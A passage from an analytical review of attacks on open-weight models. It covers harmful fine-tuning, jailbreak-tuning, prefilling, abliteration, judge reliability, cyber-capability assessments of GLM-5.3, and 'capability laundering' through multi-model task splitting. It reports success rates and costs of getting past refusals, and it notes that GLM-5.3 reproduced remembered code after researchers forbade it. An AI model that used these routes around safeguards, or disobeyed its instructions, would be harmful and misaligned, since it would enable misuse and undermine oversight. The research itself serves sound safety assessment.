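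The limit is also a little noisy. Hossain and colleagues used 560 MMLU-Pro questions, so a score of 45% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. Chance will have decided whether some borderline trials counted.

### Results on undefended models

Every model's worst score exceeded 0.74 on StrongREJECT's scale of 0 to 1. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had worst scores of 0.86 to 0.90, and their averages over all the malicious attacks were almost as high, at 0.82 to 0.85. An attacker who is willing to try different settings apparently doesn't need the best attack, because most work nearly as well.

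The malicious fine-tuning attacks had these average scores across the 21 models:

| Attack | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Jailbreak-tuning, competing objectives | 0.84 |
| Harmful fine-tuning, all weights | 0.82 |
| Harmful fine-tuning, LoRA | 0.81 |
| Jailbreak-tuning, trigger phrase | 0.79 |
| Harmful fine-tuning in French | 0.76 |
| Jailbreak-tuning, style remark | 0.76 |

Jailbreak-tuning with competing objectives was the most severe attack on 14 of the 21 models, but it beat ordinary harmful fine-tuning by only 0.02 on average. Murphy and colleagues had found much larger differences in closed models that customers can fine-tune. GPT-4o scored about 0.35 after ordinary harmful fine-tuning and at least 0.7 when the training also included a style remark.

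Murphy and colleagues' tests on two small open-weight models suggest why the lead shrank. The choice of jailbreak mattered at moderate levels of training. When training was very light, all the attacks did little, and when it was very heavy, all of them did about as much damage as they could. Anyone with the weights can train as heavily as they like, so jailbreak-tuning probably adds less to an attack on an open model than on a closed one, where the company controls the training.

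Jailbreak-tuning also tends to leave general ability intact. Three of the four OpenAI models that Murphy and colleagues compared scored about as well on MMLU afterwards as before, but GPT-4.1 mini did worse after every kind of fine-tuning they tried.

The embedding attack did comparatively little damage to models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Harmless fine-tuning did less damage than harmful fine-tuning but still raised the scores. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 after the two harmless attacks. That figure overstates the risk of making a model harmful by accident through ordinary fine-tuning, because here too the search picked the most harmful of 40 trials.

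### Base models and chat models

Post-training (the stage that turns a base model into an assistant) had opposite effects in the two largest families. After tampering, Qwen3's chat models were less harmful than its base models, while Llama-3's chat models were more harmful than its base models. The table shows scores from a second judge, a small model trained to reproduce StrongREJECT ratings, averaged over the malicious attacks. The main judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave higher scores, but the pattern was the same.

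| Family | Parameters | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3 | 1.7 billion | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3 | 4 billion | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Llama-3 | 1 billion | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3 | 3 billion | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Llama-3 | 8 billion | 0.73 | 0.76 |

StrongREJECT's separate ratings help explain the difference. By the main judge's ratings, the tampered 4-billion-parameter Qwen chat model refused 15% of the time, compared with 9% for its base version, and its harmful answers were slightly less specific and convincing. Based on these averages and the StrongREJECT formula, refusals account for nearly two-thirds of the gap and weaker answers for the rest. At 8 billion parameters, the difference in refusals almost disappeared.

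In the Llama family, post-training mostly improved the quality of harmful answers. Both 8-billion-parameter versions refused 10% of the time after tampering, but the chat version's answers were slightly more specific and convincing. The difference in quality was larger at 1 billion parameters, where the chat model also refused less often. Learning to follow instructions seems to have also made these models more useful to an attacker. Nobody outside Alibaba knows exactly how it trained Qwen3 to be safe, so the comparison can't show which part of the training caused the difference.

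Smaller models can also look safer than they are. The 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen base model refused about as often as the 8-billion-parameter one (12% versus 10%), but its average score on the main judge's scale was lower (0.76 versus 0.84) because it wrote worse answers.

Higher harmfulness scores in base models don't necessarily mean that an attack removed safeguards, because many of these models rarely refuse requests to begin with. When Hossain and colleagues read ten answers from the untampered 1-billion-parameter Llama base model, nine merely continued the user's prompt. Fine-tuning taught this model to answer questions, which raised its harmfulness score without breaking any safeguard. The chat version of Mistral-7B was also a weak test because it scored 0.64 before tampering. Its final score of 0.90 is due more to weak initial safety than to the attack.

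### Larger models

The University of Waterloo's press release about TamperBench is titled *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, but "leading" slightly overstates the main experiment. As of late 2026, 8 billion parameters is small for an open-weight model, and the leading ones can have hundreds of billions.

Hossain and colleagues ran a smaller experiment on two larger models, with 30 trials per attack. After harmful LoRA training, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter models in the same families. After jailbreak-tuning, Qwen3-32B scored 0.88, almost the same as the smaller Qwen3 model's 0.89. The LoRA runs used different training data from the main experiment, so the small increases may not mean that larger models are easier to tamper with. Still, the results make it unlikely that size alone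 protects a model, at least up to 70 billion parameters.

### Prefilling, which needs no training

Prefilling takes very little compute, so researchers can test it on much larger models. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) tried 23 types of opening for the model's answer on 50 models from six developers. They prepared five versions of each type for every request, which gave an attacker 115 attempts per request. Most of their 179 requests concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They counted an attempt as a success only if two automatic judges both rated the answer harmful, one of them on a scale that required strong, usable help.

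The best single strategy succeeded on 74% of requests to GLM-4.7 and on more than 90% of requests to Kimi-K2-Thinking, DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-120b and the instruction-following version of Qwen3-Next. When the attacker could use all 23 strategies, the success rate approached 100% for nearly every model. Larger models were generally no more resistant than smaller ones in the same family.

An attacker who makes 115 attempts may succeed even without prefilling, so Struppek and colleagues also sent each request 115 times without it. DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of these requests, which left little room for prefilling to raise the rate. Kimi-K2-Thinking and Qwen3-Next refused much more consistently, so their results are better evidence that prefilling itself causes the harmful answers.

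The attack's success depended heavily on the choice of opening. Across six recent models, the best strategy had an average success rate of 73.7%, compared with 19.6% for a generic expression of willingness. The models often returned to refusing after a simple opening, which suggests that their refusals depend somewhat less on the first few words than those of the Llama-2 models that Qi and colleagues studied.

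Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before their final answer, produced the most varied results. When Struppek and colleagues prefilled the working, most of these models wrote the harmful material in the working, then often refused in the final answer. The researchers count this as a success, which seems right for an open-weight model because whoever runs it can read the working.

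OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was harder to attack. Prefilling its reasoning succeeded on only 25% of requests, even with every strategy available. Success rose to at least 99% when the attack skipped the reasoning and prefilled the final answer, but this also made the model worse at reasoning tasks. Its accuracy on a set of maths problems fell from 96.2% by 10 to 54 percentage points, depending on the strategy. An opening tailored to how this model reasons succeeded on 92.2% of requests and lowered maths accuracy by only 4.8 points.

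The reasoning version of Qwen3-Next was the most resistant of the six models, though attacks still succeeded 75% of the time when all 23 strategies were available. The best general strategy had a success rate of about 32%. An opening tailored to the model raised this to 54.8%, and then cutting its reasoning short raised it to 83.8%. These reasoning models are more resistant, but their extra resistance seems to depend partly on the attacker not having studied the particular model.

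Struppek and colleagues also compared prefilling, which is the easier attack, with abliterated copies of three models. Given five attempts at each request, the abliterated reasoning version of Qwen3-Next answered 78.2% of requests, the instruction-following version 91.6% and gpt-oss-120b 98.3%. Prefilling reached similar totals but needed up to 115 attempts. A judge model preferred the prefilled answers from gpt-oss-120b in 86.9% of comparisons. For the two Qwen models, it preferred the abliterated answers in 92.2% and 85.8% of comparisons, so prefilling can give less substantial answers.

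### How far to trust the judges

All these scores come from automatic judges, and two studies in 2026 found serious errors in such judges. In *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026) kept the judging instructions fixed and changed only the judge model, and the reported success rate of one jailbreak went from 6% to 88%. Each judge also guided the attack it was scoring, so some of that difference may come from the attacks themselves. This problem doesn't arise for the abliterated models in the same study. For an abliterated Qwen model, matching refusal phrases gave a success rate of 88%, the StrongREJECT rubric 40%, and Davis and colleagues' own method 12%. Their method is deliberately strict and misses many successes, so the true rate is probably above 12%.

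When Davis and colleagues used judges with only 8 to 12 billion parameters, the StrongREJECT rubric gave plain refusals an average score of around 0.3 instead of the correct 0. Mu found much better agreement with human labels and suggests that StrongREJECT benefits from rating refusal and quality separately instead of asking for a single verdict. The rubric seems sound with a capable judge, but its scores can be unreliable with a weak one. Hossain and colleagues' two judges gave the tampered Llama-3-8B-Instruct averages of 0.85 and 0.76, so their absolute scores could easily be off by 0.1. The two judges' agreement about which models are worse is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the second judge was trained on ratings from the same kind of judge as the first.

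*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with 6,642 human labels and found them on average only slightly better than chance. The people labelled only answers that a StrongREJECT judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out most of the obvious refusals. The study therefore shows that judges do badly on doubtful cases, but it is weaker evidence of their accuracy over all answers. It covers ordinary harmful requests and prompt-based attacks, not fine-tuning.

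Judges seem to agree more about tampered models. Cao and colleagues had two judges label answers from models fine-tuned on harmless data. The judges agreed on 98.7% of answers after LoRA training and 93.3% after full fine-tuning, which had made the answers less fluent. But *A Coin Flip for Safety* found groups of requests on which its judges were nearly unanimous and still wrong.

False alarms by the judge distort results most when an attack gets many attempts and needs only one success. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers will flag at least one in a set of 115 about 69% of the time, if its errors are independent. *A Coin Flip for Safety* includes a comparison in which an attack that relied on many attempts had the highest success rate before correction for such errors and the lowest afterwards. Struppek and colleagues reduced the risk by requiring two judges to agree, and the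 low rates for some models without prefilling suggest that false alarms on plain refusals were rare. Their totals for all 23 strategies are still less reliable than their results for single strategies, which allow only five attempts. TamperBench averages its scores over many requests, so a few false alarms would barely change them.

### Searching attackers and ordinary ones

TamperBench estimates what a persistent attacker can achieve. Picking the best of 40 trials slightly inflates the result, because some trials score well by luck. An attacker who follows one set of instructions once should expect a lower score.

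But the search is not very expensive. Murphy and colleagues' fine-tuning runs on small open-weight models took 15 minutes on average on high-end processors, so 40 runs would take about ten hours. Casper and colleagues estimate that even quite long tampering runs cost tens of dollars. Worst-case results also matter more for open-weight models than for a system that each attacker has to break separately, because attackers can share a finished model.

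A single best score can't show how quickly a model's safeguards failed. *TamperTest*, another framework for testing tamper resistance, tracks a model's safety and ability throughout an attack and combines the results into one measure. This could distinguish a model whose safeguards fail almost immediately from one whose safeguards last for most of the training, even if both finish with the same score.

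### Compliance and competence

Souly and colleagues found that jailbreak prompts tend to make a model's answers worse as well as more compliant. The MMLU results for jailbreak-tuning suggest that fine-tuning can avoid this drop in quality, but MMLU measures general ability, which is only indirect evidence of how good the harmful answers are.

Kabir and Tiganj checked the answers more directly, with a benchmark that separates valid harmful answers from invented or useless ones. They tested three ways of removing refusals on two models, and between 67% and 82% of the compliant answers were valid. After abliteration, the Llama model complied with 77.6% of requests but gave valid harmful answers to only 60.0% of all requests. Counting compliance alone would overstate the harm by more than a quarter in that case.

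The worst result came from the Llama model that had lost nearly all its maths and coding ability during supervised fine-tuning. It complied with 46.0% of requests on this benchmark and gave valid answers to 30.9%, despite an almost perfect harmfulness score on simpler requests. The same training did less damage to the Qwen model's abilities, and 80% of its compliant answers were valid.

Struppek and colleagues didn't check whether the answers in their prefilling study were factually correct. They expect that most of the answers are correct, because the same models are usually accurate about harmless subjects. This assumption is plausible for requests for general information, which make up most of their test, but weaker for technical problems that take several steps of reasoning, especially when the attack works by stopping the model from reasoning before it answers.

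## What large models can do once refusals are gone

The models in TamperBench's main comparison had at most 8 billion parameters, which limits how much they could help with a difficult attack. Larger open-weight models give a better indication of the danger, which their developers and rival developers have begun to measure.

### Willingness and ability

Fine-tuning can make a model willing to help with harm and better at doing so. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) treats these as two separate attacks. Anti-refusal training needs only examples or rewards that favour compliance. Adding ability in a field such as biology takes specialist data, a lot of computing power and people who know how to use both.

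FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, calls the difference between a model's dangerous capabilities with and without its safeguards the "safety gap". A simplified version shows how the gap depends on ability. Suppose a model could complete a share $a$ of harmful tasks if it tried. It attempts a share $c_0$ of them with its safeguards intact and a share $c_1$ after an attack. If its refusals are unrelated to whether it could do the task, the gap is

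$$G = a\,(c_1 - c_0).$$

Suppose an attack raises the share of harmful tasks that two models attempt from 5% to 95%. If the first model can complete 10% of the tasks, its gap is 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09. If the second can complete 60%, its gap is 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.54. The attack removes refusals equally well from both, but the attacker gains six times as much from the second model because it can complete six times as many of the tasks.

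Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues measured the gap for FAR.AI in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) by removing the safeguards from Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters and testing their biochemical and cyber capabilities. The gap widened as the models grew. The formula predicts this if larger models know more and lose their refusals about as easily as smaller ones, which is roughly what Hossain and colleagues found for models with up to 70 billion parameters.

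A small gap can be misleading, though. If a model attempts nearly every harmful task before anyone tampers with it, $c_0$ is already close to 1 and the gap is close to zero, however dangerous the model is.

A compliant model can still be of little use. Some of its answers will be wrong, as Kabir and Tiganj found, and a novice may not be able to tell which. Long tasks are harder still because errors accumulate. If an attack has 20 steps and each depends on the one before, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish only $0.9^{20} \approx 12\%$ of its attempts. At 99% per step, it will finish about 82%. Real models can detect a mistake and try again, so this arithmetic is too pessimistic, but it may help explain why several generations of models can fail at a long task before a new one quite suddenly succeeds.

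### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues tried to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity, a process they call malicious fine-tuning. They assumed a skilled attacker who could collect specialist data and spend millions of dollars on computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

They first removed the refusals with reinforcement learning. The refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its scores on general benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Kabir and Tiganj later got much the same result with far smaller models.

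Wallace and colleagues also trained the model on biology questions and had it use a web browser. The largest gain came on a test requiring long written answers about biological threats. The released model scored zero because it refused, while the fine-tuned model beat the human expert baseline of about 20%.

Much of this gain came from ability the model already had. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology improvements to removing refusals and giving the model a browser. The fine-tuned model was still worse than the experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though some of the training had targeted that skill. This weakness matters because someone whose experiment has failed needs to know why, and a fluent account of the theory may not tell them. Asking the model the same question several times and taking the most common answer didn't help either.

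OpenAI had also cut several biology datasets roughly in half when it first trained gpt-oss. To see whether this had made a difference, the researchers gave the same anti-refusal training to o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability that had received the full amount of data, and compared the two models. They did about equally well on biology, so halving the data had apparently had little effect.

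### Why the cyber training added so little

For cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 "capture-the-flag" challenges, exercises in which the solver breaks into a deliberately flawed system to find hidden text. The model worked in a coding environment with a command line, standard security tools and a browser. The researchers kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

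The model's score on those challenges rose slightly, by an amount that could be chance. The harder tests used simulated networks, where a model has to explore and chain many actions together. Every version of gpt-oss scored zero on these tests unless it received hints, and so did o3, the OpenAI model used for comparison.

The original gpt-oss had never refused any of these cyber tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Browsing rarely helped the trained model, which didn't try to use the browser in 74% of its attempts and found something helpful there in only 4%. Most of its failures had little to do with security. It misjudged how long commands would take, mishandled its tools and abandoned promising approaches too early. More practice at security puzzles was unlikely to fix these general weaknesses, because the model had already been trained extensively to work as an agent.

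Wallace and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning and having the model choose the best of several possible next actions, but none of these additions gained more than four percentage points. More attempts would help more. They estimated by extrapolation that the model would solve 75% of the professional challenges if it had 367 attempts at each. Someone working on their own computer to find flaws in public code could tolerate that many failures, but someone trying to stay unnoticed inside another organisation's network probably couldn't.

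### A decision based on comparisons

Under OpenAI's policy, a model reaches the "High" capability threshold in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get otherwise, towards creating a known biological threat. Wallace and colleagues compared the fine-tuned model with o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below the threshold, and with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. They didn't test novices directly.

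On OpenAI's own biology tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one test and lower on the rest. On tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. The study's summary that gpt-oss "underperforms" o3 is therefore better supported for cybersecurity than for biology.

The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally more capable in biology than the other open-weight models tested, but not by much. The comparison favoured gpt-oss because the researchers hadn't maliciously fine-tuned the other models, which might have matched it with the same treatment. This strengthens the conclusion that releasing gpt-oss would add little to what attackers already had.

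According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High capability in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. The findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

This conclusion was reasonable for one model in August 2025, but it is weak evidence about the open-weight models of late 2026. In July 2026, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, assessed Z.ai's GLM-5.2. It found overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, a closed OpenAI model from December 2025, and cyber capabilities similar to those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. OpenAI was already treating its ChatGPT Agent as High in biology in July 2025. An open-weight model that matches GPT-5.2 overall has quite possibly passed that level too, although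 a general comparison can't establish this for biology.

GLM-5.2 also needed little or no tampering. CAISI found that its safeguards allowed it to help develop cyber exploits, which are code that takes advantage of software flaws. The non-profit SaferAI placed the model only a few months behind the leading closed models on cyber and biology tasks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks in SaferAI's tests, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber benchmark on it.

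### Inkling and the moving baseline

Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, used a similar comparison when it released its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, which the company published on 31 July 2026, describes internal evaluations, tests by four outside organisations, and a fine-tuning study meant to bring out the models' worst-case capabilities.

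The internal evaluations covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, and tested both what the models knew and whether they could apply it in realistic settings. A second set covered ordinary misuse, including when the models used tools. A third paired harmful prompts with similar harmless ones in text, images and audio across 17 languages. Both models' results were in line with those of other open-weight models in all of these areas. Of the outside testers, FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous capabilities, Scale AI looked for general policy violations, Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage.

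The company concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It had also considered whether Inkling might make an existing capability easier to use, for instance because it is easy to customise or can work with images and sound. This was sensible, because a model that is much easier for an amateur to run and adapt is more dangerous than another with the same scores.

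Thinking Machines Lab acknowledges that showing a model doesn't advance the dangerous frontier is "important but not sufficient". The baseline is whatever other developers have already released, so it rises with each release. If each developer releases a model that scores 3 points above the best open-weight model on some dangerous skill, and considers 3 points immaterial, then after ten releases the best open-weight model scores 30 points higher, though no single decision looks reckless. Wallace and colleagues warned of the same problem and recommended judging absolute risk as well. A large jump by one developer also raises the baseline, which lets every later model of similar ability pass the test.

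### GLM-5.3

Such a jump came two weeks after the Inkling assessment. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company cited the model's skill at finding and exploiting security flaws as the reason.

GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes every improvement to post-training in the GLM-5.3 model card. The company wrote that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected", with scores on exploitation benchmarks more than doubling.

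This contrasts with gpt-oss, whose cyber skills barely improved with extra training. Z.ai was improving its model's coding and handling of long tasks at the same time, and weaknesses in those areas had held gpt-oss back. Z.ai may also have used far more training than OpenAI assumed an attacker could manage. Still, the gpt-oss result doesn't show that later training can add only a little cyber ability to a finished base model.

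Anthropic's Frontier Red Team published its own analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), on 29 September. It compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to vetted defenders since April because that model could build exploits without human help. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), a blogger's account of the analysis, gives the results of two benchmarks.

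In the first, ExploitBench, the model must write a complete exploit for a known bug in Chrome's JavaScript engine. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough to be chance. In the second, which has 100 tasks, the model must take full control of an open-source program. GLM-5.3 scored 4% and Mythos Preview 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored zero. Anthropic regards this as crossing a threshold. The scores are low, but an attacker who can easily retry doesn't need a high success rate.

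Anthropic's researchers also worked with the model directly. One set it to work on a popular browser for a day, giving it less than an hour of attention. It found several previously unknown bugs and combined them into a working attack. Anthropic reported the bugs to the browser's maintainer. In another session, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash built a working attack from a known bug in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human help. The run would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. Both sessions had expert supervisors, so they show that the models can save an expert a great deal of time, but not how often a less skilled user would succeed.

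### How far behind the best closed models?

GLM-5.3 was nearly equal to Mythos Preview but still behind the best closed models of the time. Baptista and Chen reported Z.ai's own comparison with Mythos 5, a newer Anthropic model. The two were almost equal at finding and confirming flaws, scoring 84.5% (GLM-5.3) and 83.8% (Mythos 5) on the CyberGym benchmark, but Mythos 5 was much better at turning flaws into attacks. Z.ai also timed both models at building attacks. After two hours, Mythos 5 had finished 181 tasks and GLM-5.3 had finished 105. After six hours, the gap had widened to 247 against 130.

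In its 17 September assessment, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far and placed it about four months behind the best American models. GLM-5.3 scored 9.4% on ExploitGym, an exploitation benchmark, while the best American model scored 44.4%.

The reported ExploitBench scores look contradictory at first:

| Tester | GLM-5.3 | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 12.2% | 13.7% (Claude Mythos Preview) |
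| Z.ai | 54.4% | 78.0% (Mythos 5) |
| CAISI | 61.1% | 100% (best American score) |

Anthropic counted only complete exploits and scored every attempt separately. CAISI took the best of three attempts at each task and gave partial credit. A model that often gets most of the way to an exploit will score far higher under CAISI's method, so scores can be compared only within a row.

### What it cost to remove the refusals

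GLM-5.3 refuses some requests, such as a plain demand to attack a critical system. Fasano and colleagues tried three ways around these refusals in a simulated setting, with 50 trials of each variant. According to Vonk, telling the model it was in an authorised security exercise worked 64% of the time. Prefilling its reasoning, as if it had already decided to go ahead, worked 92% of the time, and abliteration worked every time.

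The team removed the model's refusals by editing its weights, without fine-tuning. The abliterated model refused 2% to 12% of clearly harmful requests, down from over 90%, and did as well as before on science questions. The work took about 2,200 hours of processor time and cost roughly $4,400. The more widely quoted figure of $1,200 is Anthropic's estimate for a team that has done it before and would need only about 600 hours.

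Either sum is far smaller than the millions that Wallace and colleagues allowed for adding ability. Most attackers would pay even less, because others posted modified copies of GLM-5.3 online within days of its release. The science scores are good evidence that the edit left the model's general ability intact, but weaker evidence about exploit-building, which depends on long stretches of work with tools. Even so, Hadetskyi and colleagues found that abliteration did little damage to general knowledge in 24 other models, and a large hidden loss of coding skill would be surprising.

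Fasano and colleagues add that the same attacks did not succeed against Claude models with their safeguards in place. By Vonk's account, only the cover story was a direct comparison. Anthropic's API doesn't allow prefilling, and outsiders can't edit Claude's weights because Anthropic hasn't released them. The cover story result is therefore some evidence of how well each company trained its model to refuse, while the other two results mostly reflect whether the company published its weights.

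### A competitor's evidence

Anthropic sells closed models, and GLM-5.3 is a cheap alternative to them. Vonk notes that a report that describes open weights as dangerous and recommends that governments test GLM-5.3's successors benefits the company commercially, even if its concern is sincere. Vonk adds that Anthropic described the model as released "without meaningful safeguards" and left out Z.ai's two-week delay. Z.ai may well have spent those weeks strengthening refusals that proved easy to remove.

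Sources other than Anthropic support the main findings. Z.ai itself advertised the model's leap in exploitation skills, and CAISI confirmed that it leads other open-weight models, though CAISI's assessment of how close it comes to the best closed models was less alarming. The figures on the removal of refusals and its cost are Anthropic's own, but they fit what other researchers have found with other models.

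*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes another outside test, run by the AI security company Irregular. Its researchers gave the official version of GLM-5.3 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents. Each required the model to choose a route, carry out steps that depended on one another and recover from failures. The model completed three of the 13 at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Closed models had begun to make similar progress with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. A year before Irregular's test, gpt-oss and o3 could not finish any of OpenAI's simulated networks without hints. The two sets of tests differ, but it is hard to attribute the change to that alone.

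The unmodified GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's tasks. In safety-gap terms, $c_0$ was already 1 in this test, so removing refusals would have added nothing. For cyber work that looks like ordinary security testing, the price of abliteration may therefore matter less than the model's skill.

Irregular also found evidence that tests using planted flaws can overstate how well a model finds new ones. It had planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs it examined, the model had drawn on code it remembered from training. A model that remembers the original program can spot a planted flaw by noticing what has changed, which is much easier than finding an unknown one. GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory even when the researchers forbade it. Irregular had seen closed models rely on remembered code too. Memory can't explain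 the unknown browser bugs that GLM-5.3 found in Anthropic's session, and it doesn't easily explain the model's progress through simulated networks.

Running the model is a further obstacle. GLM-5.3 is far too large for a laptop, so an attacker has to rent data-centre hardware or find a company that hosts a modified copy. This will deter some casual users, but the expense is modest for a criminal group.

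## Sending a task to several models

An open-weight model without refusals is still weaker than the best closed models, whose safeguards remain in place. An attacker may be able to get around those safeguards by using several models. The simplest way is to ask a second model when the first one refuses.

### When one model refuses

Suppose three models refuse a certain kind of request 95%, 90% and 20% of the time. An attacker who tries all three gets no answer only if all three refuse. If their refusals are independent, the probability of this is

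$$0.95 \times 0.90 \times 0.20 = 0.171.$$

The refusals of real models are unlikely to be independent, because developers train them on similar ideas of what is harmful. Even so, the share of requests that all three models refuse must be between 5% and 20%. It can't exceed 20%, because the most permissive model refuses only that share. The models answer 5%, 10% and 80% of requests, so even if no two answer the same request, together they answer 95% and all three refuse the remaining 5%. Similar training probably puts the true figure near the upper end of this range.

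A set of models is never stricter than its most permissive member. If the set includes an unrestricted model, at least one model will accept any request the attacker sends.

That sounds worse than it is, because the most permissive model is often the least capable. Suppose the three models would complete 60%, 40% and 10% of these tasks if they tried. The first then completes 0.05 × 0.60 = 3% of the tasks it receives, the second 4% and the third 8%. If all of this is independent, the chance that at least one model completes a given task is

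$$1 - 0.97 \times 0.96 \times 0.92 \approx 0.14.$$

When the attacker sends each whole request to every model, 83% of the requests get an answer from at least one model, but the attacker completes only 14% of the tasks. This method never combines the first model's ability with the third model's compliance.

### Splitting the task

Splitting a task between models can combine one model's lack of restrictions with another's greater capability. An unrestricted orchestrator does the plainly harmful parts and sends a stronger consultant only the hard parts that look harmless. The consultant can contribute without being jailbroken, even if it refuses every request it recognises as harmful.

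An attacker who splits a task runs a new risk, because one refusal can block the whole plan. If a task has six necessary parts and the consultant has a 10% chance of refusing each, it will refuse at least one of them $1 - 0.9^6 \approx 47\%$ of the time. Using several models also reduces this risk. If a second model refuses 10% of the time, independently of the first, both refuse a given part only 1% of the time, and the chance that the plan is blocked falls to about 6%.

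In 2023, Glukhov and colleagues argued that no system of refusals can guarantee safety, since some harmful tasks are combinations of harmless ones. Jones and colleagues cited this argument, extended it to tasks that also have an openly malicious part, and tested it on real models in 2024.

### The 2024 experiments

In Jones and colleagues' main experiment, the attacker wanted code that did a useful job but contained a deliberate security flaw. They paired each of 100 programming questions with three possible flaws, making 300 tasks. A model from Anthropic's Claude 3 family first wrote a solution without being told about the flaw, and a weaker open-weight model then added the flaw. GPT-4 judged whether the code worked and contained the flaw.

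They also tested whether splitting the task was enough without a second model. Each model attempted the tasks alone in two ways, once in a single step and once by doing both halves itself. The table gives success rates in percent, with the better of the two attempts under "alone".

| Weaker model | Alone | With Claude 3 Haiku | With Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0 | 11.0 | 10.0 |
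| Llama 2 13B | 0.0 | 2.3 | 4.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.3 | 39.0 | 42.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3 | 42.0 | 49.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3 | 24.3 | 31.3 |

Claude 3 Opus, the strongest of the family, never succeeded alone because it nearly always refused. The often-quoted jump to 43%, when it worked with Llama 2 70B, was the largest gain of any pairing. Mixtral succeeded 25% of the time alone and gained only 6 points when paired with Opus. Splitting the task without a stronger partner made Mistral 7B less successful, with its rate falling from 24% to 17% when it did both halves.

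Jones and colleagues concluded that the attack improves as either model improves. Their figures support this better for the weaker model than for the stronger one. Going from the smallest Claude 3 model to the largest never added more than 8 points, whereas going from Llama 2 13B to 70B added nearly 39. Increasing the weaker model's size didn't always help, though, as Llama 2 7B did better than the 13B version.

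The experiment is limited because Claude 3 Opus wrote the questions, GPT-4 marked the answers, and the tasks were about as hard as exercises in an advanced programming class. Jones and colleagues argue that a jump from 3% to 43% is too large for the marking to explain, which seems right for that pairing.

A person had decided in advance how to split these tasks. For hacking scripts and manipulative tweets, Jones and colleagues automated the splitting. The weak model proposed harmless tasks related to the harmful one, the strong model solved them, and the weak model used the solutions as examples when it attempted the original task. Combinations of models again did much better than single models. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), which built on this method, also attributed the gains to the stronger model's answers.

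In both versions, the plan was fixed from the start. Jones and colleagues expected an attacker to get further with a weak model acting as an agent that called the strong one whenever it got stuck.

### Isolating what the consultant adds

Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft tested such an agent in September 2026 and called the attack "capability laundering". In each round, their orchestrator checks the state of the task, sends the consultant a question if it needs to, and then takes an action or submits an answer. Every question goes to a fresh copy of the consultant, which has no record of earlier questions. The consultant can test a calculation or a program in its own workspace but has no access to the target.

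The orchestrators were four abliterated open-weight models: Gemma-4-31B, Gemma-4-12B, Muse-Glimmer-30B and Qwen3.6-27B. For the cyber tasks, the consultants were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

The supporting software, or harness, also helps the orchestrator, since it keeps notes, trims old material and interrupts a model that is going round in circles. To separate the consultant's contribution from the rest, Russinovich and colleagues ran four versions of the experiment, with up to three attempts per task in each:

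- The closed model gets the whole task, with only its provider's normal safeguards. This shows whether it has the ability.
- The closed model gets the whole task and an added policy prompt that tells it to refuse harmful work. This shows whether it withholds the ability.
- The orchestrator works alone with the full harness.
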